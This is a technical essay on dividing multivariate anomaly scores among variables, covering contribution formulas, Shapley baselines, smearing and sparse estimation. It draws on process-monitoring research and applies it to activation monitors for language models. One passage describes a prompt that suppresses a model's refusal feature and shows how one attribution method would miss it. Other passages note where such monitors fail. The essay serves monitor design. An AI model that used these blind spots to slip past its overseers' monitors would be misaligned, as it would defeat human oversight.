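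Engineers usually chart both statistics because each misses what the other detects. Forcina, Lepore and Paynabar (2026), in *Statistical Process Monitoring of Functional Linear Models*, criticise an earlier method for ignoring variation outside the retained components and so missing changes there. *Quantum Spectral Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes SPE as the usual default when only one chart is possible, because SPE directly tests whether a case has left the plane. T² is better for anomalies that stay on the plane but lie unusually far along one of its low-variance directions.

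A combined index adds the two after dividing each by its own limit, δ² for SPE and τ² for T²:

φ = SPE/δ² + T²/τ²

All these scores can be written as xᵀMx, where M is a square matrix of weights. The diagonal entries of M weight the square of each variable, and the other entries weight the products of pairs of variables. In the table below, the columns of P are the kept components, the columns of R are the discarded ones, and Λ holds the variances of the kept components.

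| Score | M |
|---|---|
| SPE | RRᵀ |
| T² | PΛ⁻¹Pᵀ |
| Combined index | RRᵀ/δ² + PΛ⁻¹Pᵀ/τ² |
| Squared Mahalanobis distance | Σ⁻¹ |

If the operator keeps every component, T² becomes the squared Mahalanobis distance. Unlike that distance, SPE does not divide squared deviations along the residual directions by their variances, so it avoids greatly magnifying a tiny deviation where the variance is very small.

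### Three contribution formulas

Van den Kerkhof and colleagues point out that no single way of dividing such a score is correct. Alcala and Qin (2011) showed in *Analysis and generalization of fault diagnosis methods for process monitoring* that five existing methods were special cases of three general ones. Each of the three formulas that Van den Kerkhof and colleagues compare can be derived in a line or two.

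**Complete decomposition** uses the square root of M, the matrix M^½ that gives M when multiplied by itself. The score is then the squared length of the list M^½x, and a squared length is a sum of squares:

CDᵢ = ((M^½x)ᵢ)²

For SPE, M^½ equals M, so the contribution is the squared residual x̃ᵢ², where the residual is the difference between the variable's value and its reconstruction on the plane. For the Mahalanobis distance, M^½ converts the correlated variables into uncorrelated ones with variance 1. Each converted variable corresponds to one of the originals but has some of the others mixed in, so its square also depends on those others.

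**Partial decomposition** multiplies x by Mx, entry by entry:

PDᵢ = xᵢ(Mx)ᵢ

This gives each variable its own squared term and half of every term it shares. At (2, 2), for example, A and B each get half of their shared term of −37.9, so each contributes 2.1.

**Reconstruction-based contribution** comes from Alcala and Qin, in *Reconstruction-based Contribution for Process Monitoring*. It asks how far the score would fall if one variable took its best possible value while the others stayed as they are. Subtracting an amount f from variable i changes the score to

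xᵀMx − 2f(Mx)ᵢ + f²Mᵢᵢ

This is smallest when f = (Mx)ᵢ/Mᵢᵢ. Substituting that value shows that the score falls by

RBᵢ = ((Mx)ᵢ)²/Mᵢᵢ

The amount f also estimates the size of the fault. Cartocci and colleagues used it to estimate the error in an aircraft's airspeed reading.

| Formula | Do contributions sum to the score? | Can they be negative? | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete decomposition | Yes | No | How large is this variable's entry after M^½ has transformed the case? |
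| Partial decomposition | Yes | Yes | How much does this variable's deviation add, if variables split their shared terms equally? |
| Reconstruction-based | Not in general | No | How far would the score fall if this variable alone took its best value? |

An engineer may be using more than one formula without noticing. According to *Evaluation of Diagnosis Methods in PCA-based Multivariate Statistical Process Control* (Fuentes-García, Maciá-Fernández and Camacho, 2017), the most widely accepted practice is to plot partial contributions for T² but complete contributions, the squared residuals, for SPE. The bars on the two charts therefore measure different things, even for the same alarm.

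### Three answers for one point

At (2, 0) the squared Mahalanobis distance is 21.1. The matrix M has 1/0.19 on its diagonal and −0.9/0.19 elsewhere, so Mx = (10.5, −9.5). Its square root has 1.94 on the diagonal and −1.22 elsewhere, so M^½x = (3.89, −2.44). The formulas then give:

| Formula | Feature A | Feature B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete decomposition | 15.1 | 5.9 | 21.1 |
| Partial decomposition | 21.1 | 0 | 21.1 |
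| Reconstruction-based | 21.1 | 17.1 | 38.1 |

The reconstruction-based figures are the easiest to interpret. If A drops to 0, the point moves to the centre and the score falls to 0. If B rises to its predicted value of 1.8, the score falls to 4, which is A's own squared deviation. Either change would stop the alarm. The two contributions add up to more than the score because each measures the effect of changing one variable while the other stays the same.

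The formulas disagree because either feature could be at fault. A may be too high, or B may have failed to rise with it. Reconstruction scores A 4 units higher than B, but only because A = 2 is rarer than B = 0 among trusted cases. That difference would be evidence that A is at fault if faults in A and B were equally common. The reference set contains no faults, so it can't show whether they are.

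Partial decomposition leaves out the second explanation. It multiplies by xᵢ, and B's deviation is zero, so B receives none of the score however strongly the other features predict that it should be active. In a language model, A might respond to requests for dangerous information and B might become active when the model is about to refuse. A prompt that suppresses the refusal could produce a point like (2, 0). Partial decomposition would then assign the whole score to the subject of the request and none to the missing refusal.

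A feature that is only partly suppressed can receive a negative contribution. At (2, 1), B has risen, but by less than the predicted 1.8. The score is 7.4, and partial decomposition assigns 11.6 to A and −4.2 to B. The negative sign means B's rise makes the case look more normal than it would with B at its mean. An operator who looks only for large positive bars would miss that B is still well below its predicted value.

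The choice of score also affects the division. If the detector uses SPE with one component kept, the score at (2, 0) is 2. Complete decomposition assigns 1 to each feature, partial decomposition assigns 2 to A and 0 to B, and reconstruction assigns 2 to each. Two of these formulas now score A and B equally, although the case and the reference set are the same as before.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. A player's Shapley value is the average change in the winnings when that player joins the team, taken over every possible order in which the players could join one at a time. For an alarm, the variables are the players and the anomaly score is the winnings. The method also needs a rule for what value a variable has before it joins.

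In *Multivariate outlier explanations using Shapley values and Mahalanobis distances*, Mayrhofer and Filzmoser (2022) proved that when absent variables are set to their means, the Shapley values of the squared Mahalanobis distance equal the partial decomposition, which is (x − μ) multiplied, entry by entry, by Σ⁻¹(x − μ).

The proof is short. When variable i joins a set S of variables that are already present, the score changes by

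Mᵢᵢxᵢ² + 2xᵢ × (sum of Mᵢⱼxⱼ over the variables j in S)

Across all possible orders, any other variable j joins before i exactly half the time. Averaging therefore halves the factor of 2, leaving

Mᵢᵢxᵢ² + xᵢ × (sum of Mᵢⱼxⱼ over all j other than i) = xᵢ(Mx)ᵢ

Nothing in this argument depends on M being Σ⁻¹, so the same result holds for SPE, T² and the combined index.

Shapley values normally take a great deal of computation when there are many variables, because n variables form 2ⁿ possible sets. Here they are an intermediate step in computing the score, so they require almost no extra computation. The result also gives partial decomposition a justification that engineers' formulas often lack. When absent variables are set to their means, it is the only division that sums to the score, treats interchangeable variables alike and never lowers a variable's share when its effect on the score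 grows in every combination. *Robust covariance estimation and explainable outlier detection for matrix-valued data* (2024) restates this uniqueness under the same condition.

In a remark, Mayrhofer and Filzmoser state that setting absent variables to their means gives the same distance as analysing only the variables present. This is true when the variables are uncorrelated but not in general. When A is at 2, the squared distance is 4 if A is analysed alone and 21.1 if B is included at its mean. The distance is larger because B is still part of the calculation, and it is unusual for A to rise while B stays at its mean.

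### How the baseline changes the answer

The values that stand in for absent variables are called the baseline. The central conclusion of the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) is that every attribution method makes assumptions and that researchers should report the ones they make. The point (2, 0) shows how much the attributions depend on the baseline. Each row below gives exact Shapley values for the same squared Mahalanobis distance, assuming that the reference set follows a bell curve.

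| Values given to absent features | Feature A | Feature B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their means | 21.1 | 0 | 21.1 |
| Random trusted values, ignoring the features present (marginal) | 20.1 | −1.0 | 19.1 |
| Random trusted values that fit the features present (conditional) | 11.5 | 7.5 | 19.1 |
| The values that make the score smallest | 12.5 | 8.5 | 21.1 |

The marginal and conditional values sum to 2 less than the score because trusted cases score 2 on average, and with these baselines, the values account for only the excess above that average.

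The baselines that respect the correlation give B about 40 per cent of the total, while the others give it zero or a negative share. Sarpong and Commey note that the marginal and conditional versions agree only when the features are independent. A detector that looks for broken correlations is useful only when the features are dependent, so the two versions will disagree in the cases where it is useful.

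Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, argues that the marginal version is preferable and the conditional one is causally unsound. The argument has some force if the question is which inputs the scoring formula responds to, because an operator can feed the formula any combination of values. But for an anomaly score, removing B is supposed to show how unusual A is by itself, and the marginal baseline instead creates combinations that are, on average, even more unusual than the original. When A is held at 2 and B is drawn at random, independently of A, the average score is 26.3, higher than the 21.1 that needs explaining. A baseline that preserves the correlations seems better for finding a broken relationship.

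A fixed baseline can be set at zero, the mean or the median, and *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) warns that this choice can fundamentally change an attribution. With SAE features, it can determine whether a feature's absence contributes to the score at all. Suppose a feature is active at strength 5 in 40 per cent of trusted cases and inactive in the rest, so its mean is 2 and its median is 0. If the feature is inactive in a new case, it lies 2 below the mean and can receive a contribution. Its deviation from the median is zero, so partial decomposition can't assign it anything with that baseline. A feature that is active in very few trusted cases has a mean close to zero, so its absence is nearly invisible with either baseline.

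Mayrhofer and Filzmoser give an example in which changing the baseline flags a completely different set of variables. Five variables have means of 0, variances of 1 and correlations of 0.9, and the case is (0, 1, 2, 2.2, 2.5). Measured from the means, the contributions are 0, −5.1, 9.9, 15.3 and 24.8, and their procedure flags the last three variables. Their second procedure, which fits the baseline to the variables that appear normal, gives baseline values between 2.0 and 2.3 for all five and flags the first two variables instead. As at (2, 0), the same case can be described as having three variables that are too high or two that are too low.

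The researchers call contributions measured from the means "global" and those measured from the adjusted baseline "local". They applied both procedures to data on cars from the television programme *Top Gear*. The Bugatti Veyron and the Pagani Huayra are extremely expensive, and both procedures assign the largest contribution to price. The local procedure also assigns a large contribution to the Pagani's weight of 1,350 kg, but not to the Bugatti's 1,990 kg. The Pagani is unexpectedly light for such an expensive sports car, so its weight is unusual in combination with its price.

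*OperatorSHAP* (2026) recommends reporting the baseline with every attribution, because changing the baseline changes the question being answered. For an activation monitor, this would mean stating next to each list of features what the case was compared with. An operator could also compute the contributions using two baselines and treat a disagreement as a warning that the alarm has more than one plausible explanation.

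### Scores that are not quadratic

Many detectors use scores that can't be written as xᵀMx. For example, an autoencoder compresses a case and then reconstructs it, and its anomaly score is the squared difference between the original and the reconstruction. This score is already a sum with one term per variable. PCA is the simplest autoencoder, and its terms are the squared residuals that add up to SPE.

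These terms show where the restoration failed, which may not be where the anomaly is. In *Shapley Values of Reconstruction Errors of PCA for Explaining Anomaly Detection*, Takeishi (2019) tested this on the specifications of 87 cars. In each of 957 trials, Takeishi replaced one of a car's 11 values with the highest value in the test set. In one trial the altered value was the car's weight, but the largest error was in its engine size. The altered variable had the largest error in 32 per cent of trials, while Shapley values with a conditional baseline ranked it first in 48 per cent.

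Takeishi could calculate the conditional baseline exactly because PCA has a simple probability model. For more complicated detectors, *On Anomaly Interpretation via Shapley Values* (Takeishi and Kawahara, 2020) proposed the baseline in the last row of the table above. When some variables are absent, a search adjusts them to minimize the anomaly score, with a penalty for moving far from the original case. The search needs only the score and its gradient, the rate at which the score changes with each variable, so the method works on autoencoders and Gaussian mixtures.

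Takeishi and Kawahara altered one feature at a time in six datasets and checked how highly each method ranked it, on a scale where 1 means always first and 0.5 could mean always second. For Gaussian mixtures, their method averaged about 0.78, compared with 0.51 for scoring each feature separately. For autoencoder error, the extra calculation didn't improve the average, which was about 0.72 for both their method and the plain error terms. They suggest that the simple approach did well in some cases because they had altered the features with random noise unrelated to the rest of the data.

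Integrated gradients require less computation. The method averages each variable's gradient along a straight line from a baseline to the case, then multiplies that average by the variable's total change. The contributions sum to the difference between the case's score and the baseline's. For a quadratic score and a baseline at the means, each contribution is xᵢ(Mx)ᵢ, the same as in partial decomposition. The method therefore also gives zero to a feature that stayed at its mean, even if its failure to move is what made the case anomalous.

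A straight line can also pass through combinations of values that never occur in normal data. *Score-based Integrated Gradient for Root Cause Explanations of Outliers* (2026) instead follows paths from a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn noise into realistic data step by step. The contributions still sum to the outlier score.

A detector can also test a case along many fixed directions and raise the score when the case lies too far out along some of them. *Witnesses Explain Anomalies* (2026) computes each feature's contribution from those directions, without gradients. The contribution is the feature's weight in the direction multiplied by its distance from its median. The method also records whether each feature was too high or too low, which would help an operator. But a feature at its median gets a contribution of zero, so at (2, 0) the method would identify only A.

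PCA has nonlinear versions. *SPECTRA* (2026), a system that monitors physical structures, computes T² and SPE after transforming the measurements nonlinearly. These scores are no longer quadratic in the original measurements, so the three engineering formulas can't divide them among the sensors directly.

For language models, the number of variables limits the choice of method. Takeishi and Kawahara's search runs once for each variable and once more with all of them free. They describe it as quick for datasets with 100 to 500 variables, but higher dimensions remain an open challenge. Residual streams and SAEs usually have far more variables than that, so an operator would have to shorten the candidate list before using this method. The quadratic formulas need little more than one multiplication by a matrix the detector has already computed.

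## Why does blame spread to variables that are normal?

All three engineering formulas compute a variable's contribution from a weighted sum of every variable the detector reads. A large error in one sensor or feature therefore changes the contributions of the others, an effect engineers call smearing. Smearing can give a normal variable the largest contribution, and a bigger fault doesn't necessarily make the faulty variable easier to identify.

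### A temperature that stayed on target

Van den Kerkhof and colleagues credit the first report of smearing to Westerhuis, Gurden and Smilde (2000), in *Generalized contribution plots in multivariate statistical process monitoring*. The paper's example uses two temperatures and a pressure, all highly correlated, from the heat source of an industrial process. The researchers fitted a PCA model with two components to 45 normal batches, or production runs, and constructed an artificial batch to test it. For the first half of that batch, all three readings followed their average course exactly. Then the first temperature and the pressure jumped, while the second temperature continued to follow its average course.

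The second temperature's residual should have stayed at zero, but it didn't. Westerhuis and colleagues trace the error to compression. The model reduces all the measurements to two scores and rebuilds each measurement from them. The jump changed the scores, so it also changed the rebuilt value of the second temperature, which no longer matched the normal reading.

The error even spread backwards in time. The model treated a whole batch as one long list, with each sensor at each moment as a separate variable, so the jump produced residuals in the first half of the batch, before anything had gone wrong. The researchers removed these by calculating the residuals at each moment as if the batch were still running, but the error still spread from one sensor to another. If a monitor joined the activations from many tokens into one list, an unusual token late in a prompt could similarly raise the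 contributions of earlier ones.

A fault can also spread physically and make other readings abnormal, whereas smearing gives large contributions to readings that are normal. In a simulated rubber-making process, Westerhuis and colleagues added impurities to the feed halfway through a batch. The largest contributions came from the reactor temperature, two temperatures in the cooling system and the rate of energy release. The impurities had slowed the reaction, the reactor had cooled slightly, and the cooling system had responded. These readings were abnormal, so their large contributions were accurate, even though none of them was the cause.

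### Every contribution contains every variable

The squared prediction error (SPE) shows most simply where the leak comes from. If mᵢⱼ is the entry in row i and column j of its matrix M, the residual of variable i is

x̃ᵢ = mᵢᵢxᵢ + (sum of mᵢⱼxⱼ over all j other than i)

The residual of variable i is the sum of mᵢⱼxⱼ over all variables j. Complete decomposition squares this residual, partial decomposition multiplies it by xᵢ, and reconstruction squares it and divides by mᵢᵢ. Smearing comes from the cross-terms, where j ≠ i. If variable j has a fault of size f and all the others are at their means, variable i still has a residual of mᵢⱼf.

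Van den Kerkhof and colleagues write these weights in terms of the r components that the operator keeps:

mᵢᵢ = 1 − (pᵢ₁² + pᵢ₂² + … + pᵢᵣ²)

mᵢⱼ = −(pᵢ₁pⱼ₁ + pᵢ₂pⱼ₂ + … + pᵢᵣpⱼᵣ)

Here pᵢₖ is the loading of variable i on component k, or its weight in that component. The formulas for T² have the same structure, except that they divide each product by the component's variance, or by its standard deviation for complete decomposition. A component with a small variance therefore has a large effect on T² contributions.

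Partial decomposition assigns zero contribution to a normal variable that is exactly at its mean. Van den Kerkhof and colleagues note that multiplying by each variable's own deviation reduces smearing but allows negative contributions, like B's at the point (2, 1). Westerhuis and colleagues show that T² contributions can turn negative in the same way, which makes the other contributions add up to more than the score.

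### Correlation and the number of components

Correlated variables tend to have similar loadings, so the products in mᵢⱼ add up instead of cancelling. Van den Kerkhof and colleagues conclude that smearing is generally worse between correlated variables if the operator keeps a sensible number of components.

The full Mahalanobis distance behaves in the same way. Suppose feature A is faulty and feature B is at its mean. The share of the score that complete decomposition assigns to B depends only on their correlation:

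| Correlation between A and B | Share assigned to B |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 7% |
| 0.9 | 28% |
| 0.99 | 43% |

This is a drawback for anyone who chose the Mahalanobis distance to detect broken correlations. A stronger correlation makes a break easier to see in the score, but makes it harder to tell from complete decomposition which variable broke it.

The number of components also matters. When variable j alone is faulty, its share of the SPE score under complete decomposition is exactly mⱼⱼ, the jth diagonal entry of the SPE matrix. Each variable i contributes mᵢⱼ²f², so the faulty variable contributes mⱼⱼ²f². The contributions add up to mⱼⱼf² because multiplying the SPE matrix by itself leaves it unchanged, and dividing the faulty variable's contribution by this total gives mⱼⱼ.

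The diagonal entries of M add up to the number of discarded components, so the share assigned to the faulty variable, averaged over all the variables, equals the fraction of components discarded. Cartocci and colleagues, for instance, kept 14 components for 18 aircraft sensors. If one sensor were faulty, complete decomposition would on average assign it only 4/18, or 22 per cent, of the SPE and assign the other 78 per cent to working sensors. The faulty sensor could still rank first, because the 17 others divide the remainder, but it is certain to do so only if its share is at least half.

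Keeping fewer components reduces this kind of smearing, and keeping none removes it. But with no components, SPE becomes the diagonal Mahalanobis distance, which misses broken correlations.

### A fault in one variable of three

Alcala and Qin use a process with three variables and one residual direction to show that complete decomposition can rank a normal variable first. The direction is (0.8, 0.5, 0.33), and a fault adds 10 to variable 3 while the other two stay at their means. The residual is about 3.3 times the direction, or roughly (2.7, 1.7, 1.1), and the SPE is 11.

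| Formula | Variable 1 (normal) | Variable 2 (normal) | Variable 3 (faulty) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete decomposition | 7.0 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| Partial decomposition | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Reconstruction-based | 11 | 11 | 11 |

Complete decomposition gives variable 1 a contribution nearly six times that of the variable that failed. Any departure from the model plane lies along the one residual direction, and variable 1 has the largest weight in that direction, so it has the largest residual whichever variable is at fault. A larger fault doesn't change the ranking, because doubling the fault multiplies all three contributions by four.

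Variable 1 also has the largest contribution in normal operation, for the same reason. Westerhuis and colleagues proposed giving each variable its own control limit, based on its contributions in normal batches, so that an engineer doesn't mistake a contribution that is usually large for a sign of a fault. In this example, the limits would correct the bias towards variable 1 but wouldn't identify variable 3, because all three contributions would exceed their usual levels by the same factor. Alcala and Qin derived similar limits for reconstruction-based contributions and concluded that these limits can't identify the faulty variable, because smearing also affects the normal ones.

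Reconstruction produces a three-way tie because changing any one variable can return the case to the plane. Lowering variable 3 by 10, variable 2 by 6.6, or variable 1 by 4.1 would each be enough. With one residual direction, the model has learned only one relationship among the three variables, which is that 0.8x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.33x₃ is normally close to zero. When that sum is too large, we can't tell from the relationship alone which variable is responsible.

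The same problem occurs whenever the residual space has one dimension, however many variables there are. Ji, He and Zhou (2016) point out in *On the use of reconstruction-based contribution for fault diagnosis* that reconstruction also fails when the operator keeps only one component. Fuentes-García and colleagues prove that, for T² with one component, every variable gets the same reconstruction-based contribution.

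Partial decomposition gives a perfect answer in the table only because the normal variables are exactly at their means. Suppose the readings without the fault would have been (1, −1, −0.9), an ordinary point on the plane. After a fault of 10 in variable 3, the contributions are 2.7, −1.7 and 10.0, so variable 3 still clearly ranks first. After a fault of 2, they are 0.53, −0.33 and 0.24, and variable 1 ranks first. A fault of that size could still raise an alarm if the residuals are normally very small.

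### What reconstruction guarantees

Alcala and Qin proved that reconstruction never ranks a normal variable above the faulty one when a fault affects a single variable and the other deviations are negligible. The theorem holds for SPE, T² and the combined index.

For a fault of size f in variable j, the contributions of the faulty variable j and a normal variable i are

RBⱼ = mⱼⱼf²

RBᵢ = mᵢⱼ²f²/mᵢᵢ

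So the theorem requires that mᵢⱼ² is never greater than mᵢᵢmⱼⱼ. To see why it can't be, consider an imaginary case in which variable i has the value mᵢⱼ, variable j has the value −mᵢᵢ and everything else is zero. Its score is

mᵢᵢ(mᵢᵢmⱼⱼ − mᵢⱼ²)

None of these scores can be negative, and mᵢᵢ is positive, so the expression in brackets can't be negative either. That completes the proof.

The result also follows without algebra, because restoring the faulty variable to its mean removes the whole score, and changing a normal variable can't remove more than that.

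The theorem allows ties, as the three-variable example shows. A tie occurs when changing a normal variable would also bring the score to zero. Ties can't occur with the combined index, because every departure from the means has a positive score. Adjusting a normal variable leaves the fault in place, so the score stays above zero and the faulty variable ranks strictly first. The same is true of the full Mahalanobis distance. *Unification of Contribution Analysis for Process Monitoring*, a short companion paper by Alcala and Qin, extends the guarantee to several related methods, including some that compare the angle of a faulty measurement with the direction of each variable.

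Complete decomposition does not guarantee that the faulty variable ranks first. For SPE, the faulty variable ranks first only if mⱼⱼ is at least as large in absolute value as every mᵢⱼ in the same column, which is not always true.

Real faults are often modest, and the other variables are seldom exactly at their means. Alcala and Qin therefore ran a simulation in which three random factors and some noise determined six variables. They created 2,000 faults, each adding an amount between 0 and 5 to one variable chosen at random. SPE detected 78.4 per cent of them, the combined index 76.5 per cent and T² only 25.7 per cent. For the faults that each score detected, the table shows how often the faulty variable had the largest contribution. In each cell, the first figure is for complete decomposition and the second for reconstruction.

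| Contributions computed from | Faults detected by SPE | Faults detected by T² | Faults detected by the combined index |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPE | 78.3% / 90.9% | 60.7% / 91.1% | 78.0% / 91.2% |
| T² | 46.8% / 57.6% | 93.8% / 95.8% | 48.0% / 58.3% |
| Combined index | 95.3% / 97.9% | 100% / 100% | 97.0% / 99.0% |

Reconstruction did at least as well as complete decomposition in every comparison, but the choice of score often mattered more than the choice of formula. For faults detected by SPE, complete decomposition had a success rate of 78.3 per cent. Switching to reconstruction raised this to 90.9 per cent, while applying complete decomposition to the combined index raised it to 95.3 per cent. This is probably because the cross-terms of SPE and T² tend to have opposite signs, so they partly cancel when the combined index adds the two scores.

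The 93.8 and 95.8 per cent figures for T² cover only the quarter of faults that T² detected, which were probably among the easier ones to locate. On the faults that SPE detected, T² contributions located the fault correctly only about half the time.

Smearing is as much of a problem outside chemical plants. In the trials on car specifications, Takeishi also tried replacing a variable's value with the lowest in the test set instead of the highest. The altered variable then had the largest reconstruction error in only 27 per cent of trials, and one of the three largest, out of 11 variables, in only 47 per cent.

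### When two variables fail together

Alcala and Qin's theorem covers a fault in one variable. When two variables are faulty, reconstruction can rank a normal variable first, even if every variable without a fault is exactly at its mean.

If three sensors normally rise and fall together and the model keeps one component with equal loadings, each sensor's residual is its difference from the average of the three. When sensors 1 and 2 both read 3 too high and sensor 3 is at its mean, the average is 2, the residuals are 1, 1 and −2, and the SPE is 6. Complete decomposition assigns the sensors 1, 1 and 4, and reconstruction assigns them 1.5, 1.5 and 6. Both methods rank sensor 3 highest, although it is the only one working correctly. This happens because the model has learned that the three sensors agree, and the smallest change that restores agreement is to raise sensor 3.

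Partial decomposition correctly assigns 3, 3 and 0. But when two faults partly cancel in the residual, it can give one of the faulty variables a negative contribution, which ranks that variable below a normal variable at its mean.

Van den Kerkhof and colleagues measured how often such failures occur. Their simulation also had six variables and three underlying factors. For each fault size from 0.1 to 4, they generated 3,000 cases with one faulty variable and another 3,000 with two faulty variables whose errors were equal in size. They evaluated every case, whether or not it would have raised an alarm. As a baseline, they ranked the variables without the PCA model, by how many standard deviations each was from its own mean.

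For single faults, reconstruction applied to SPE performed best. It and partial decomposition outperformed the baseline when the faults were small, and all three reached 100 per cent when the faults were large. Complete decomposition did worse than both reconstruction and partial decomposition.

For double faults, the baseline had the highest success rate overall. Partial decomposition did better than reconstruction and complete decomposition, probably because it multiplies each residual by the variable's own deviation and so stays closest to the raw data. Complete decomposition applied to SPE was right in at most 7 per cent of cases. That is no better than guessing if a correct answer means ranking both faulty variables above the four normal ones, because a random ordering would do so one time in 15, or 6.7 per cent of the time.

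The researchers also varied the number of components. The data had three underlying factors, and reconstruction applied to SPE located single faults less often with two or four components than with three. For double faults, partial decomposition applied to T² did about equally well with two or three components but much worse with four. The fourth component is mostly noise and has a small variance. T² divides by that variance, which probably explains why including the fourth component made the results so much worse.

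An unusual prompt is likely to change many of a language model's features at once, so the results for double faults are probably a better guide to activation monitors than the guarantee for single faults. However, both simulations had far fewer variables than a language model has.

### Should an operator just read the data?

Smearing disappears only if the coefficients of the cross-terms are zero, so that each variable's contribution depends only on its own deviation. Van den Kerkhof and colleagues therefore recommend using all the variables together to detect a fault but examining them one at a time to isolate it.

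The researchers recommend discarding the principal components at the isolation stage only when nobody knows what the components mean, which they say is usual with process data. When engineers have a clear physical interpretation of the components, they advise looking at which component scores have moved. For example, if a component represents the heat balance of a reactor, an unusual score would direct the engineer to that part of the process and the sensors that measure it.

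Fuentes-García and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from wider tests on simulated data with 10, 100 or 1,000 variables, a simulated yeast process and real network traffic. They altered one to three variables at a time and compared the average contribution of the altered variables with that of the rest. Squaring each variable's own standardised deviation usually separated the two groups at least as well as the multivariate methods. The main exception was SPE on datasets with about as many variables as observations, where the standard contributions and reconstruction did better.

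These results depend heavily on the kind of fault. Van den Kerkhof and colleagues added an error to each faulty reading, and Fuentes-García and colleagues replaced readings with values extreme enough to push a score to twice its limit. Both procedures tend to move the faulty variables away from their means, so checking one variable at a time will reveal them. But a variable can also be faulty because it failed to move, as feature B may have at the point (2, 0), where the same check would find only A.

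The same cross-terms cause smearing and make it possible to notice a missing response. A formula that lets A affect B's contribution can flag B when B should have risen and didn't, but it can also flag B when only A is wrong. Van den Kerkhof and colleagues attribute the underlying limitation to PCA itself, which models correlation and not causation, so contribution plots highlight groups of correlated variables. An operator who treats such a group as a list of places to look will be misled less often than one who trusts the largest contribution.

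## What reduces the spread of blame, and what does each remedy cost?

Smearing comes from the cross-terms that link each variable's contribution to every other variable. A remedy can either drop those terms or keep them and assume that faults affect few variables, stay within known groups, or spread along known lines of influence. Researchers have tested these remedies on simulations, industrial equipment, cloud services and gene measurements. None of those tests used a language model, so every application to activations below is an inference.

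### Inspecting one variable at a time

Van den Kerkhof and colleagues' advice, to detect with all the variables but isolate one at a time, removes smearing completely. It also discards the information that may have raised the alarm. Suppose features A and B, whose correlation is 0.9, are at (1.5, −1.5). The squared Mahalanobis distance is

D² = (2.25 + 4.05 + 2.25) / 0.19 = 45

If trusted cases follow a bell curve, only about one in 6 billion scores this high. But about 13 per cent of them have A at least 1.5 standard deviations from its mean, and the same percentage have B that far from its mean, so an operator who checks the features separately finds nothing wrong with either.

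With thousands of variables, the check also flags too many of them. Chen and colleagues' detector for language models reads 16,384 SAE features. If these were independent and followed bell curves, a rule that flags anything more than three standard deviations from its mean would flag about 44 features on a normal input. Raising the limit to about 4.7 standard deviations would cut the chance of flagging any feature on such an input to 5 per cent, but the rule would then miss a real change of four standard deviations.

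The problem is worse for SAE features, which are mostly zero and don't follow bell curves. A feature that has strength 1 in one trusted case in 1,000 and is inactive in the rest has a standard deviation of about 0.03, so each time it fires at that strength, it is about 32 standard deviations above its mean. Counting how often trusted cases reach the same value would be a fairer test, but if all 16,384 features were this rare, a normal input would still activate about 16 of them.

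### Adjusting several variables together

Reconstruction can rank a normal variable first when two variables fail, because it adjusts only one at a time. The obvious extension is to adjust a whole set S. The most that the score can then fall is

(Mx)ₛᵀ (Mₛₛ)⁻¹ (Mx)ₛ

(Mx)ₛ holds the entries of Mx that belong to the set, and Mₛₛ is the matching block of M. When the set contains one variable, the formula gives the reconstruction-based contribution. For the full Mahalanobis distance, the remaining score equals the distance computed from the untouched variables alone. The goal is therefore to find a small set of variables whose removal makes the rest look normal.

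There are about 7 × 10¹¹ ways to choose three features out of 16,384. A computer testing a million sets a second would need more than eight days to explain one alarm. Searching only the 300 or so features active on a typical token would leave a manageable number of sets, about 4.5 million, but it would exclude any feature whose absence caused the alarm.

Carlos Felipe Alcala-Perez's thesis, *Reconstruction-based contribution for process monitoring*, proposed a sequential method for multiple sensor faults and included an example with two. A simple sequential search adjusts the variable with the largest contribution, recomputes the others' contributions, and repeats until the score is back within its limit. This takes very little computation, but an early mistake can end the search too soon. In the earlier example of three sensors that normally agree, sensors 1 and 2 both read 3 too high. Sensor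 3, the healthy one, has the largest contribution, and raising it by 3 brings the SPE to zero, so the search stops after adjusting the wrong sensor.

An exhaustive search for the smallest set would give the same wrong answer, because one sensor is enough to restore agreement. The limit depends on the number of discarded components, q, which is the dimension of the residual space. Two different sets of variables can leave the same residual whenever they contain more than q variables between them, so SPE can guarantee a unique smallest explanation only for faults in at most q/2 variables. Cartocci and colleagues discarded four components for their 18 aircraft sensors, so even without noise they could be sure of separating at most two simultaneous faults.

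### Filtering the data before reconstruction

In *Weighted Reconstruction-Based Contribution for Improved Fault Diagnosis*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2013) attribute smearing to the detector's projection of data into a smaller space. Faults in two different sensors are at right angles to each other before projection but can lie along the same line afterward. The estimated size of one fault then includes part of the other. This happened in Alcala and Qin's three-variable example, where every fault left a residual along the single remaining direction.

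To reduce smearing, Xu and colleagues filter the new data through a set of fault directions at right angles to one another before computing the reconstruction-based contributions. An adjustable coefficient lets an operator reduce the leak between variables by accepting more bias from the normal data, so that the contributions include more ordinary variation. Xu and colleagues report improvements in numerical experiments with faults in one sensor and in several. The best coefficient probably depends on how large the fault is compared with normal variation, which an operator facing a new kind of anomaly wouldn't know.

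### Looking for the fewest changes

Sparse estimation replaces the search over sets with a single optimisation. It estimates a list of adjustments f, one for each variable, by minimising

(x − f)ᵀM(x − f) + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + … + |fₙ|)

The first term is the score that remains after the adjustments. The second term is a penalty. Without it, setting f equal to x would always bring the score to zero, and the method would select every variable that wasn't exactly at its mean. The penalty increases with the size of each adjustment, and because it uses absolute values instead of squares, it sets many adjustments to exactly zero. Statisticians call this method LASSO, short for "least absolute shrinkage and selection operator". The penalty weight λ controls how many variables the method selects.

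LASSO gives a short list, but the list can be wrong. At (2, 0), with the full Mahalanobis distance as the score, it selects A alone for every λ below about 21 and nothing above that. It never selects B, even if the fault is that something suppressed B. In Alcala and Qin's three-variable example, a fault added 10 to variable 3, but lowering variable 1 by 4.1 would also have brought the SPE to zero. LASSO penalizes larger adjustments more, so it selects variable 1, which is normal.

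A short calculation shows when this happens. If only variable j is faulty and the others are at their means, LASSO selects j alone, for any λ small enough to select something, provided that

|mᵢⱼ| ≤ mⱼⱼ for every normal variable i

For SPE, complete decomposition needs this same condition to rank the faulty variable first, but reconstruction doesn't. LASSO handles several faults in one calculation but lacks the guarantee that reconstruction offers for a single fault.

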